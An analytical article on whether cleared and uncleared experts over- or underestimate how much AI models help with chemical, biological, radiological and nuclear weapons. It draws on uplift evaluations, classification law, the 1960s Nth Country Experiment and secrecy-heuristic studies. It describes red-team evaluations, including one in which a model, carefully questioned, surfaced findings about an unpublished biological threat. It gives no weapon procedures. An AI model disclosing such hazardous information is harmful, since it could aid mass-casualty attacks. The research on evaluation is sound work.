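# Do experts with and without security clearances misjudge AI weapons uplift in opposite directions?

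## What cleared experts know and how an uplift estimate can be biased

AI developers and governments try to estimate how much an AI model would help someone make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon. Some of the relevant knowledge is classified, and specialists disagree about how this biases the estimates. Some argue that evaluators without access to it systematically underestimate the danger, because they cannot recognise a hazardous answer when the reason it is hazardous is classified. Others argue that specialists with access overestimate the danger, because their institutions reward warnings or because they assume a classified fact must be rare and powerful. Both claims may be true, and either may hold for nuclear weapons but not for biological ones.

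OpenAI's account of testing its o1 model in 2024 supports the view that classified knowledge matters for estimating uplift. OpenAI used no US classified information and acknowledged that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in nuclear weapons development. It still judged, from open information, that the model could not meaningfully help. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), an official of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the US nuclear stockpile, called the agency's expertise "uniquely situated" for such testing. Neither statement shows whether outsiders overestimate or underestimate uplift, because missing evidence can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

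### Clearance, need to know and the relevant secrets

A security clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets. In the United States, the executive order *Access to Classified Information* (1995) sets three conditions for access. Officials must find the person eligible after a background investigation, and the person must have a demonstrated need to know and sign a nondisclosure agreement. When deciding eligibility, officials look for loyalty, trustworthiness, discretion, sound judgement and freedom from conflicting allegiances, but not scientific skill.

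The need-to-know rule narrows access much further. Before sharing a secret, its holder must determine that the other person needs that specific information for an authorised government task, and access ends when the need ends. A chemist with a clearance for work on detectors may therefore never see a file on an old weapons programme.

For most subjects, a fact becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it. The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) allows this only if the government owns, produced or controls the information, and disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. The expected damage determines the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

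Nuclear weapons information falls under a stricter rule. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* defines this legal category as all information on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has removed from it. Restricted Data can be secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a physicist with no government ties. Arvin Quist's *Security Classification of Information* traces the category to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, in which Congress extended the wartime atomic bomb project's rigid controls into peacetime. Biology and chemistry have no such category, so a virologist's university research ordinarily stays open. The gap in knowledge between people with and without access to classified information is therefore probably widest on nuclear questions.

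Four kinds of secret matter to an estimate of what AI adds, and they bear on different parts of it:

- Weapon design information shows which steps are hard and which errors are fatal, so it helps an expert judge whether a model's advice would work.
- Results of past programmes show how often trained teams failed, and at what. They bear mainly on what people can achieve without AI.
- Intelligence on who is trying to build a weapon bears on the number and skill of the people a model might help.
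- Results of AI tests bear on what people can achieve with a model. Governments have begun to keep some of these secret too.

An expert who knows a great deal about what is secret may still know little about what a determined amateur could find, because classification is poor evidence that outsiders lack the information. Under the White House's 2009 classification order, a leak does not by itself declassify a fact, and officials may classify a compilation of public facts if the combination reveals something new. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) says that physicists could readily have worked out much of the nuclear information that the US government later declassified.

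### Uplift as a difference between two probabilities

Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using an AI model:

Uplift = P(success with AI) − P(success without AI)

The term after the minus sign is the baseline, which is what the same person could achieve with the internet, books and other people. An expert who estimates uplift has to judge both terms, even when asked only about the model, and the error in the estimate is the error in the first term minus the error in the baseline. The table below shows an invented case in which a person's true chance of success is 2% without the model and 5% with it.

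| Expert's view | Without AI | With AI | Estimated uplift | Error in uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 2% | 5% | 3 points | none |
| Amateurs are helpless on their own | 0.5% | 5% | 4.5 points | 1.5 too high |
| Models are useless at practical work | 2% | 2.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 too low |
| Weapons are easy to make anyway | 10% | 12% | 2 points | 1 too low |
| Everything is somewhat easier than it is | 6% | 9% | 3 points | none |

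The expert who thinks weapons are easy to make gives the most alarming probabilities in the table and still underestimates uplift, so an expert can be alarmed about weapons without being alarmed about AI. Overall danger depends on how many people try, how likely each is to succeed and how much harm a success would do. An analyst who learns from secret intelligence that more groups are seeking a weapon should raise the estimate of danger, but hasn't learned how much a model improves one group's chances. More attempts do make a given uplift more harmful, and a model might lead more people to try. Surveys that ask how worried an expert is about AI and weapons combine these quantities in a single answer.

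Evaluations show that a model's capability can be a poor guide to the uplift it gives. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had people with little training write attack plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Some had only a search engine, some had a model from the start, and some planned without the model and then revised with it. Specialists scored each plan's accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success without knowing which group it came from. Plans written with the model's help were sometimes rated as highly as expert instruction, but the study confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

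The comparison in that design can also cancel some of the specialists' bias. They estimated the probabilities of success, so any general optimism or pessimism affected the scores. If they overrated every plan by the same number of points, subtracting one score from another removed the error. The error would remain if they overrated more polished plans by more, which is a possible concern with text from a language model.

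Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, built a baseline into their questions by choosing prompts that a person could not easily answer with ordinary search tools. Fifteen specialists rated 942 of a model's responses. At the more cautious of two cut-offs, 88% of the responses passed for accuracy, but only 10% passed for accuracy, completeness and hazard together. At the stricter cut-off, the shares were 63% and 1%. A reviewer who checked only accuracy would have judged the model much more dangerous than one who considered what a malicious user could do with the answers.

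The choice of baseline can change an estimate as much as any fact about the model. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer compared its model with an openly downloadable one and judged the added contribution to biological weapons capability immaterial. Suppose, in the invented case above, that an older open model already raises the person's chance from 2% to 4.5%. A new model that raises it to 5% gives an uplift of half a percentage point compared with the open model and three points compared with the internet alone. The smaller figure suits a decision about releasing one more model, and the larger one describes what AI has added in total. Each release in a series could look immaterial compared with the last while the total kept growing. Two experts who give these two figures do not disagree, so a researcher who scored both against a single true value would wrongly find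 at least one of them biased.

### Signed error, and why nobody can easily measure it

To say that a group is biased is to say something about its average. Take each estimate, subtract the true value, keep the plus or minus sign, and average the results:

Bias = average of (estimate − truth)

A positive result means that the group overestimates uplift, and a negative result means that it underestimates it. A group's bias is separate from how widely its members' estimates scatter. Four experts whose errors are +3, −3, +2 and −2 points have no bias as a group, though each is wrong. Four experts who are all one point too high agree perfectly and have a bias of +1. The dispute is over whether uncleared experts have a negative bias and cleared experts a positive one.

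Comparing the two groups' estimates cannot show whether they err in opposite directions, because the same gap is consistent with different errors. Suppose cleared experts put a certain uplift at 6 points on average and uncleared experts put it at 2. If the true uplift is 4, the cleared experts overestimate it and the uncleared experts underestimate it. But if it is 2, only the cleared experts are wrong; if it is 6, only the uncleared experts are; and if it is 8, both groups underestimate it, the uncleared by more. A survey can measure the gap, but finding the direction of each group's error requires some outside standard for the true uplift.

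Such a standard is scarce for mass-casualty weapons because successful attacks are so rare. If the chance of a successful attack is one in a thousand each year, the probability of twenty years without one is about 98%. If the chance is one in a hundred, the probability is still about 82%. Twenty years without a successful attack is therefore weak evidence about which of two experts is closer to the truth, even if their estimates differ by a factor of ten. Uplift is even harder to observe, because a recorded attack would show what one person did with AI, but we would have to guess what that person could have done without it.

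Experiments could fill the gap, but the law restricts them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than a hundred experts, explains that researchers who study AI assistance with weapons risk inadvertently breaking national security laws or the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons. Many therefore measure how much a model helps with harmless substitute tasks, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. Somebody then has to judge how much harder or easier the real task would be. Secret knowledge could help most at this step, where outsiders are also least able to check it.

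Bengio and colleagues also note that relevant data are often classified, particularly on how states use AI, and that some evaluators withhold results they consider too sensitive. They conclude that it is unclear whether existing evaluations underestimate or overestimate the risk, partly because of this secrecy and partly because most evaluations test one tool at a time, while a real plot might combine several. A critic who holds that open evaluations clearly underestimate or clearly overestimate the risk is claiming to know more than this review could establish from the published evidence.

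Secrecy adds another obstacle, because a party to the dispute may hold the information needed to settle it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this point about a classified US scheme for testing models' hacking abilities, in which no qualified outsider can catch errors. The same argument applies to weapons. Without outside checks, an estimate of uplift that is too low can persist as easily as one that is too high.

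### Clearance, access, expertise and employer

People often use the word "cleared" to cover four different facts about an expert: whether they hold a clearance, which secrets they have seen, how well they understand the hazard, and who pays their salary. The claim that outsiders miss dangers is about which secrets an expert has seen. In this dispute, a cleared expert is therefore a specialist who holds a clearance and has had access to the classified information relevant to the hazard. An uncleared expert works only from open literature and personal experience.

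Clearance status doesn't always show whether someone knows classified information. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory asked young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only public sources. The government gave them high-level clearances because anything they designed would count as Restricted Data as soon as they wrote it down, but the experiment deliberately kept existing secrets from them. A retired weapons designer, by contrast, may have no current access to classified information but still remember a great deal of it.

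Expertise also varies widely among people with and without clearances. A budget official can hold a clearance without understanding microbiology, while a professor who has grown dangerous pathogens for thirty years may never have applied for one. The professor's tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from doing the work, may make them a better judge of a model's laboratory advice than an analyst who has read every secret report on the subject. Government employment is a poor guide to who has access to classified information, since the White House's 1995 order defines the "employees" who may receive it to include consultants, contractors and grant holders.

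The distinction matters because the proposed causes of bias depend on different facts about an expert. Experts miss information when they lack access to it, while pressure to sound a warning comes mainly from an employer. Hands-on laboratory skill could push an estimate either way, whatever the person's clearance.

Most studies relevant to the dispute record only one of the four. Ackerman and colleagues describe the field and training of their fifteen reviewers, some of whom had doctorate-level backgrounds in microbiology or related sciences, while others knew biodefence or the covert operations of terrorists and states. They don't record whether any reviewer held a clearance. OpenAI's account of its o1 tests instead emphasises access, making clear that the evaluators used no classified material. If government scientists gave higher estimates than academics, a study that recorded only their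 employers could not show whether classified information, incentives or training caused the difference. A better test would compare colleagues with the same training in the same agency, only some of whom had read the relevant files.

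## Why secrecy might push estimates up or down

Without such a comparison, people on both sides argue from how knowing or not knowing a secret should affect an estimate. Some of these effects would make uncleared experts underestimate uplift and cleared experts overestimate it. Others would do the reverse, and a few would make an expert sense more danger but calculate less uplift.

### What uncleared experts may miss

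The simplest reason to expect underestimates is that a reviewer may not recognise a dangerous answer. Suppose a weapons programme once stalled for years on a problem whose solution was an ordinary-looking fact. A model that mentions the fact has given the solution, but a reviewer who has never heard of the problem will see only textbook science. The reviewer also won't think to ask about the problem, so a test may never elicit the answer.

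Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, ran a small experiment while a report on a new biological threat was still unpublished. Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew of the report, had an hour to predict the consequences of a hypothetical release. Ten used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two used web search alone. Copies of the same model then scored the answers out of 100 against the report's findings. People with the model averaged 28.5 and people without it averaged 43.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. An old magazine article on the subject scored 36. Esvelt, who had helped write the report, then questioned the model himself while trying not to reveal the report's conclusions. The resulting summary scored 80, while a smaller model questioned the same way scored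 5.

The knowledge in that experiment was private rather than classified, but the effect should be similar. A panel of uninformed biologists would have concluded that the model had nothing useful to offer, which would have been true for users like themselves but not for a user who already suspected the threat. An informed tester could make the opposite mistake and credit the model with help that an ordinary user could never have got from it. Esvelt also could not rule out that the questions contained some of the answer. The experiment had twelve participants and covered one threat, so its scores show only that a tester's knowledge can change the result a great deal.

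Uncleared experts also lack intelligence on the people who might misuse a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks stays confidential to prevent misuse. Without that evidence, an evaluator has to guess what is holding a group back, and uplift depends on the answer. If a group has the staff and equipment but cannot solve one problem, a model that solves it might supply most of what the group lacks. If the group lacks money or a safe place to work, the model adds almost nothing.

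In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) argues in detail for giving AI companies this intelligence. Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, proposes a standing centre where cleared government and industry staff would share it and run classified tests of models. Hersman writes that companies need it to "ground theoretical risks in the real-world data" that good safeguards require. Such data can lower estimates of a risk as well as raise them.

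Hersman also points out that a company that passes on controlled weapons information can face civil penalties and criminal liability, so silence is often safer. This is a better reason to expect underestimates, because companies can freely publish reassuring test results but have a legal reason to withhold alarming ones. The results that uncleared experts get to read would therefore be skewed toward reassuring ones.

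### Who makes the claim in print

In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, an article for TIME, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that AI companies lack the classified intelligence to understand threats from states and terrorists, and that this is probably one reason why some have retreated from safety commitments. They call the result a blind spot, and come close to claiming that uncleared evaluators systematically underestimate the danger, but do not say so. Their main complaint is that companies concentrate on a lone individual who starts a pandemic, and neglect chemical weapons, explosives and organised groups. Evaluators who do the same could overestimate one hazard while missing several others.

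Government officials have gaps in their knowledge too. Hersman and Nelson find that officials do not fully understand what AI models can do and do not see the companies' data on suspicious users. A cleared expert may therefore know exactly why a weapons programme failed and still misjudge whether it could have succeeded with help from a current model.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* that existing safety assessments underestimate the risk. They attribute the error to weak benchmarks and to a mistaken belief that making biological weapons requires tacit knowledge. But either fault could affect evaluators with clearances as easily as those without.

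Other writers say that open information is not enough, but none of them says that estimates based on it are too low. OpenAI wrote that a comprehensive evaluation of nuclear risk would require work with the Department of Energy. Anthropic, in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, called such evaluation challenging for a private company acting alone. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) write in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* that some threat evaluations may need data that only governments have. In *Beyond Corporate Promises*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, supports using classified datasets to test models for chemical and biological risks.

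### Why cleared experts may see too much danger

Financial interests could instead push estimates up, because an agency that exists to counter a threat has less to do if the threat turns out to be small, and so do its contractors. *The U.S. Threat Assessment Process and Oversight for Biological Research at NBACC* (Okutani, 2007) describes a possible example at a US biodefence laboratory. The contractor Battelle carried out the Department of Homeland Security's first bioterrorism risk assessment, a classified document that the department sent to the White House in January 2006. The government uses such assessments to help decide which biodefence research to pursue. In December 2006, Battelle won the contract to run the laboratory. This is a potential conflict of interest, but it does not show that the assessment was too high.

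Okutani also describes an overestimate from the Second World War. In 1942 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences judged biological warfare feasible and even probable. Threat assessments then left out how likely an enemy was to use such weapons and concentrated on what was technically possible and what harm it would do. With little intelligence, the Americans and British assumed that their enemies had already made whatever progress they were making themselves. Germany had no such programme. Japan did have one and was using it, but not with the methods the Americans expected. By the end of the war the US programme had cost more than $44 million, or about $500 million in 2006 dollars.

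After the war, the military service behind the programme pressed to expand it, although many of its civilian scientific advisers were reluctant. This fits the argument about budgets, but the same group of advisers had earlier persuaded a sceptical military to start the programme. The wartime error of crediting every adversary with one's own knowledge would not necessarily inflate an estimate of uplift either, because it raises the baseline from which uplift is measured.

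Fear of blame gives cleared experts another reason to overestimate uplift. In testimony to a US Senate committee, *Statement of Elizabeth Goitein* (2023) says that officials who release sensitive information face harsh penalties, while nobody has faced serious consequences for classifying too much. Specialists who assess weapons hazards are in a similar position. After an attack, investigators would look for whoever had dismissed the danger, but the harm from a false alarm, such as a delayed product or a wasted budget, is spread across many people who may never learn its cause.

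Suppose an expert expects ten times as much blame for a missed hazard as for a false alarm. The expert minimizes expected blame by warning whenever the probability of a real hazard is above one in eleven, or about 9%. Such an expert could hold unbiased beliefs and still issue warnings that mostly prove false. An anonymous survey of the expert's beliefs would not reveal this bias, because it would lie in the warnings. Critics who accuse officials of threat inflation, or presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports, often have only the public warnings as evidence.

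People without clearances face such pressures too. Zelikow and colleagues warn that companies "should not grade their own homework", and a developer selling a model gains from a low estimate of uplift, whether or not its evaluators hold clearances.

### When public facts look secret

Overclassification can distort a cleared expert's view of what is already public. An expert who learns a fact from a document marked Secret may assume that outsiders do not have it. When a model then states the fact, the expert credits the model with something a search engine would have provided. People also tend to rate information more highly because it is labelled secret. Psychologists call this the secrecy heuristic, and it would add to the effect.

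Officials have long complained that the government classifies too much. Goitein cites two of them. An executive secretary of the National Security Council under President Reagan thought that only 10% of classification protected legitimate secrets, and a senior defence official under George W. Bush put overclassification at 50%. In 1970 a Pentagon task force on secrecy in science suggested that the government could usefully cut classified scientific and technical information by perhaps 90%. These figures are the impressions of people who knew the system, and they are not specific to weapons secrets. They also include secret facts that would be harmless if released, whereas the mistake about the baseline arises only when classified facts are already public.

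Some secrets do meet that stricter test. Goitein describes a US Navy report from the Second World War era, "Shark Attacks on Human Beings", which stayed classified until a congressional subcommittee asked about it in 1958. Newspapers had already covered at least five of its 69 cases, and the report included a 1916 article from a museum quarterly.

Most classification marks are also weak evidence of how dangerous a fact is, because few of the people who apply them have judged the danger. In the 2017 fiscal year, US officials made about 50,000 original classification decisions. Employees and contractors made nearly 50 million derivative ones, applying an earlier decision to a new document, often using a guide hundreds of pages long. Goitein adds that some officials classify a paper because colleagues would otherwise ignore it and its author.

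Experience may correct the mistake. Erwin Griswold, who argued the government's case for suppressing the Pentagon Papers before the Supreme Court, later wrote that "massive overclassification" quickly becomes apparent to anyone who works with secrets for long. A veteran who has learned to discount the labels might also discount one that marks a real hazard. But the veteran would still have to read open sources to find out what is public, and cleared experts may neglect that reading. Pfaff and Miller (2021), writing from inside the US intelligence community in *From a Whisper to a Shout*, say that it strongly prefers classified sources to open ones, which sometimes makes it less accurate. They also consider outside voices on national security often ill-informed, so their criticism is not an argument for trusting outsiders instead.

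Secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. *Secrecy and Error Correction in Open Source Intel*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes an unreleased US government report on Muslims in Bolivia that used only public sources and listed a Sunni organisation as Shia. A representative of the organisation wrote in with a correction after the Federation published the report, but by then the error had already spread through the government. Officials can also shut out critics on purpose. Goitein quotes a former CIA officer who called it a "tried-and-true" tactic to move an operation into a classified channel that its critic cannot enter. If cleared experts mainly fear missing a hazard, the uncorrected errors will mostly be overestimates.

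### Hidden failures and the two models of biotechnology

The mechanisms so far mostly suggest that uncleared experts underestimate uplift and cleared experts overestimate it. Knowledge of failed weapons programmes could reverse that pattern. Scientists mostly publish experiments that work, and governments have little reason to publicise weapons programmes that didn't. An uncleared expert who learns mostly from published successes may think weapons are easier to make than they are. A cleared expert who has read the files on failed programmes may be much less impressed by a model that can recite a procedure.

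According to *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, on the website Second Thoughts, most of the people who understand biological risks best work in laboratories, government agencies or national security and do not write about them publicly. Advocacy and policy organisations fill the gap, and their incentives favour worst-case scenarios. As a result, public discussion treats AI-enabled biological weapons as closer and easier to obtain than practitioners do. This is almost the reverse of the claim that outsiders are complacent. However, the article groups university laboratory scientists with government analysts, so hands-on skill might explain the practitioners' lower concern better than access to secrets does.

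Vogel's *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis* (2013) describes two models of how biotechnology spreads, both presented at a workshop in London in 2012. Gerald Epstein, then an official at the Department of Homeland Security, described the "biotech revolution" model, in which making a weapon depends on written knowledge, materials and equipment. In this model, all three are becoming cheaper and more widely available, so the number of people who can make a weapon rises steadily. Paul Martin, a sociologist at the University of Sheffield, presented the alternative, which Vogel calls "biotech evolution". In the case studies behind it, some of which followed a technology for 20 to 30 years, new biotechnologies typically took about 35 years to mature, and progress depended on teams, institutions and tacit knowledge that did not transfer easily between laboratories.

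Vogel favours the evolution model and supports it with an experiment from 2002, in which virologists built a synthetic poliovirus from materials that anyone could order. Policymakers worried that terrorists could copy the published work. Vogel studied the experiment more closely and found that its success had depended on a step the team learned to judge by sight and other senses. People without that skill failed to repeat the experiment, even with free access to the materials and written protocols. The longer case studies are less direct evidence about weapons because they covered commercial products, and a malicious group might settle for something far cruder than a company could sell.

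According to Vogel, American intelligence agencies leaned towards the revolution model despite their access to secrets, and they responded to criticism by hiring more technical specialists. The government set up a panel of outside biology experts in 2006, but Vogel found no sign that it included historians or social scientists. An analyst who has every relevant file can still overestimate a threat if nobody in the office studies why laboratories fail.

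Experts can also overlook their own skill. Vogel cites the historian of science David Gooding, who observed that once scientists master a procedure, they stop mentioning the abilities it requires when they describe it. A virologist who reads a model's instructions may fill in the gaps without noticing and conclude that a novice could use them. That would lead the virologist to overestimate uplift, and a university professor would be as prone to this error as a government scientist. Vogel adds that experts often need an outsider's questions to notice the skill they left out.

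AI could add a little or a lot under either of Vogel's models. If the revolution model is right, amateurs may already be able to do a great deal without AI, so a chatbot adds little even while the overall danger grows. But if a lack of clear written advice is all that still stops them, a chatbot adds a lot. If the evolution model is right, an AI system that only supplies text adds little, because a lack of text was never the obstacle. But a system that could coach someone through the practical work would provide help that almost no other source does.

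Brent and McKelvey think that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than Vogel's account implies. In a December 2025 edition published by RAND, they point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and to past efforts to write down the steps for producing contagious viruses. They warn that assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. The Belfer Center at Harvard also says that language models can help inexperienced people by, among other things, substituting for "previously tacit knowledge".

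The Norwegian case shows that one determined person can succeed, but because it was chosen for its success, it cannot show how many others tried and failed. It also involved an explosive, and Hersman and Nelson stress that the technical steps for explosives differ from those for transmissible viruses. Still, Brent and McKelvey identify a way for cleared experts to underestimate uplift. Past programmes failed without AI, so an expert who applies their failure rate to a person with a capable model takes for granted the disputed claim that the model cannot help with whatever went wrong.

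### Four steps and five experts

An invented example shows how these mechanisms change an estimate. Suppose a task has four steps, and that a person must complete all of them. Each probability below is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones have worked, so the chance of finishing the task is the product of the four. Without AI, the person's chances are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. A model raises steps 1 and 3 to 0.8 and does not help with steps 2 and 4:

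Without AI: 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

With AI: 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.128

Uplift: 0.128 − 0.05 = 0.078

Four of the experts in the table get one thing wrong and everything else right.

| Expert's view | Without AI | With AI | Estimated uplift | Error in uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0.050 | 0.128 | 0.078 | none |
| Cleared, thinks step 1 is secret (0.1 without AI) | 0.010 | 0.128 | 0.118 | 0.040 too high |
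| Uncleared, misses the model's help at step 3 | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 0.048 too low |
| Uncleared, does not know step 2 is hard (0.9 throughout) | 0.113 | 0.288 | 0.176 | 0.098 too high |
| Cleared, remembers failures at step 4 (0.1 throughout) | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.016 | 0.062 too low |

The fifth expert, who is uncleared, misses the help at step 3 and does not know that step 2 is hard. Together, these errors lead the expert to estimate an uplift of 0.068, which is only 0.010 too low. Someone who compared that estimate with the true value might conclude that the expert understood the task.

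An expert can be exactly right about what a model contributes and still be badly wrong about uplift, by misjudging steps 2 and 4, which the model doesn't help with. Because the probabilities multiply, an expert who overestimates the chance of success at step 2 by a factor of 2.25 overestimates the uplift by the same factor. An expert who underestimates the chance at step 4 by a factor of five divides the uplift by five. Neither error would show up if experts reported uplift as a ratio, since both experts would still correctly say that the model multiplies the person's chance by 2.56.

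Cleared experts may also make both errors at once. Suppose one wrongly believes that step 1 is secret and has also read about many failures at step 4, where the true chance of success is 0.5. If the expert puts that chance at 0.4, the estimated uplift is 0.094, which is too high. At 0.3, it is 0.071, which is too low. The estimate switches from too low to too high at about 0.33. The theory explains why an expert might make each mistake, but not which side of 0.33 a real expert would fall on, so it cannot establish whether either group overestimates or underestimates uplift.

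## Experiments on secret information and judgement

Researchers have tested parts of this theory by experiment. In the 1960s, a US weapons laboratory kept its secrets from young physicists to find out how far they could get without them. Psychologists later gave people ordinary government documents, described some as secret, and measured whether readers thought more highly of those.

### The Nth Country Experiment

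France became the fourth country with a nuclear weapon when it tested one in 1960. American intelligence analysts had been trying for years to work out which country would be next, and began to call this the "Nth country problem". In 1963, President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. The danger depended partly on how much a government could learn from public sources, and in the spring of 1964 the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, set out to measure this. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group at George Washington University, has published the surviving records.

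Livermore chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a nuclear weapon. Robert Selden, who also had a new doctorate, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966 for a regular job at the laboratory. All three held clearances, but the rules barred them from any contact with classified material, so they worked as uncleared experts would. They could use open literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help.

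A committee of laboratory staff oversaw the work and communicated with the physicists only in writing. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the final report, explained that a conversation could leak secrets through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". The physicists still reported "possible security leaks" at Livermore and in the open literature, but the government has kept the details secret. Esvelt faced the same problem sixty years later, when the questions put to an AI model may have contained part of the answer.

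Livermore expected the project to last one year, but it lasted three. The physicists picked the harder of two approaches, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and might have finished much sooner with the other. Two reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, called this a logical choice for a scientist but pointed out that a real government might prefer quick results. An equally able team that only wanted a weapon could therefore need less than three years.

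### The disputed verdict

The laboratory declared the experiment a success. Until the summer of 1968, Dobson and Selden presented it to officials around the country, including some at the CIA, the State Department and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Frank told them that only two facts about the experiment were unclassified: the physicists had used only unclassified sources, and they had succeeded. A State Department notice for one of the briefings said the physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design". Decades later, Dobson recalled Frank telling the physicists that their weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as the Hiroshima bomb.

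In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, Wellerstein (2012), a historian of nuclear secrecy, argues that the released text of the laboratory's report does not show that the design would have worked. Wellerstein points to the surviving parts of Eby and Germain's review, in which they wrote that the laboratory's own calculations, which used computer codes the physicists did not have, "disagree with both of these numbers". The government has blacked out the numbers. The reviewers also thought the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted, and called for "conservatism" in predicting it. That suggests the physicists' prediction was too high, but too little of the text survives to be sure.

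Thousands of test explosions gave American and Soviet designers their confidence, and no newcomer could replace those tests with calculations. Wellerstein therefore doubts that three young physicists could have known how their weapon would behave, and suspects that it would have yielded a few kilotons at most. Frank's remark is weak evidence against this, because "the same order of magnitude" covers a wide range and the remark was published only decades later. Wellerstein concludes that outsiders can't be sure the design was a failure, but that there is no evidence it was a success.

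The records published in 2025 weaken the second half of that conclusion. Frank's briefing and the State Department notice show that officials called the design a success at the time, although the evidence behind their verdict is still secret. The officials and the reviewers could both have been right, because the rules required a "militarily significant" explosion without defining it, so a design could have fallen short of the physicists' prediction and still passed. Wellerstein takes the phrase to mean about a dozen kilotons, a standard that a weapon of a few kilotons would have failed.

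### What the physicists' result implies for uplift

If the official verdict is right, the open literature of the 1960s was enough for a very able team to design a weapon. A cleared expert who assumed that outsiders could not do this would set the baseline too low and overestimate what an AI model adds. For example, if a model raised such a team's chance of producing a workable design from 60% to 90%, the uplift would be 30 points. An expert who wrongly believed the team had only a 10% chance on its own would put the uplift at 80 points.

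The experiment does not show that cleared experts made this mistake. Showing that would require their predictions from before the physicists started, and the published records contain none. It is also unclear why Livermore's managers sponsored the experiment. They may have already suspected that the open literature was enough.

The officials who attended the briefings learned from a largely classified project that a team could make substantial progress without secret information. That gave them reason to raise their estimate of the baseline and to expect any new source of design advice to add less. In this case, access to classified information would have lowered an estimate of uplift. The experiment did not attract wide public attention until 2003.

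Dobson and Selden's experience supports part of the claim about uncleared experts. They did not learn whether their design could work until after their final briefing, when someone with access to secrets had to tell them. An uncleared reviewer judging an AI model's answer about nuclear weapons faces a similar difficulty. However, Eby and Germain criticized the physicists for being too confident in their own work. An uncleared reviewer who was similarly overconfident in a model's work would overestimate uplift.

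The result is little evidence of what less capable people could do. At one briefing, someone asked whether any three physicists could have done it, and Frank suggested not. The laboratory selected its physicists strictly and its postdoctoral researchers even more strictly, and Frank placed these three in the top quartile of US physicists with doctorates. The three also knew from the start that a bomb could be built, which the scientists on the wartime atomic bomb project did not. An analyst who used their performance as the baseline for amateurs would greatly overestimate what amateurs can do without a model, and could miss most of the help that a model gives them.

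Livermore also tested only one team. If one in twenty such teams could produce a workable design, the laboratory would have had a 5% chance of seeing a success. A single success is therefore consistent with a wide range of baseline success rates, even for physicists this good.

Designing a weapon is also much easier than making one. The laboratory estimated that a plant to produce the nuclear material would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need a staff of several hundred. Because a country has to complete both tasks, a mistake about design matters less when the material is hard to get. If the team in the example above has only a 1% chance of obtaining the material, with or without AI, the true uplift for the whole task falls from 30 percentage points to 0.3, and the mistaken expert's estimate falls from 80 points to 0.8. The expert's error shrinks from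 50 points to 0.5, although the estimate is still too high by the same factor.

Frank doubted that even stolen plans would be enough to build an atomic bomb, though many people after the Second World War believed that the secret would fit on a few sheets of paper. Frank said in the briefings that blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on "knowledge and understanding". Frank was a cleared weapons designer, so this warning is the opposite of what the claim about threat inflation would lead one to expect. Selden, who went on to a career in weapons development, was more worried, and said in an interview after the attacks of September 2001 that a terrorist group could develop a nuclear weapon if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources.

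The experiment also provides an example of public information being labelled secret. The physicists consulted only open publications, but the Department of Energy has withheld their entire bibliography as Restricted Data. One reason to withhold it is that a list of the useful sources would save a weapons programme some of the work. But a cleared expert who first meets one of these publications in the classified report could easily mistake its contents for secrets. The National Security Archive accepts that design information deserves special protection, but has appealed against some of the redactions because the government may already have released the same information in another report.

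### Documents labelled secret

In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested the heuristic in three experiments. In the first, people making recommendations about foreign political candidates gave more weight to secret information than to public information.

The second experiment used two real government papers from 1995 about whether the United States should prevent a sale of fighter jets from Belarus to Peru. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, the State Department's paper supported intervention and the National Security Council's opposed it. The researchers told some participants that the State Department's paper had been classified when the decision was made, and told the others that the National Security Council's had. In an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *Secret Information Is More Trusted*, the researchers say most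 people thought the paper they were told had been classified was more accurate and better reasoned.

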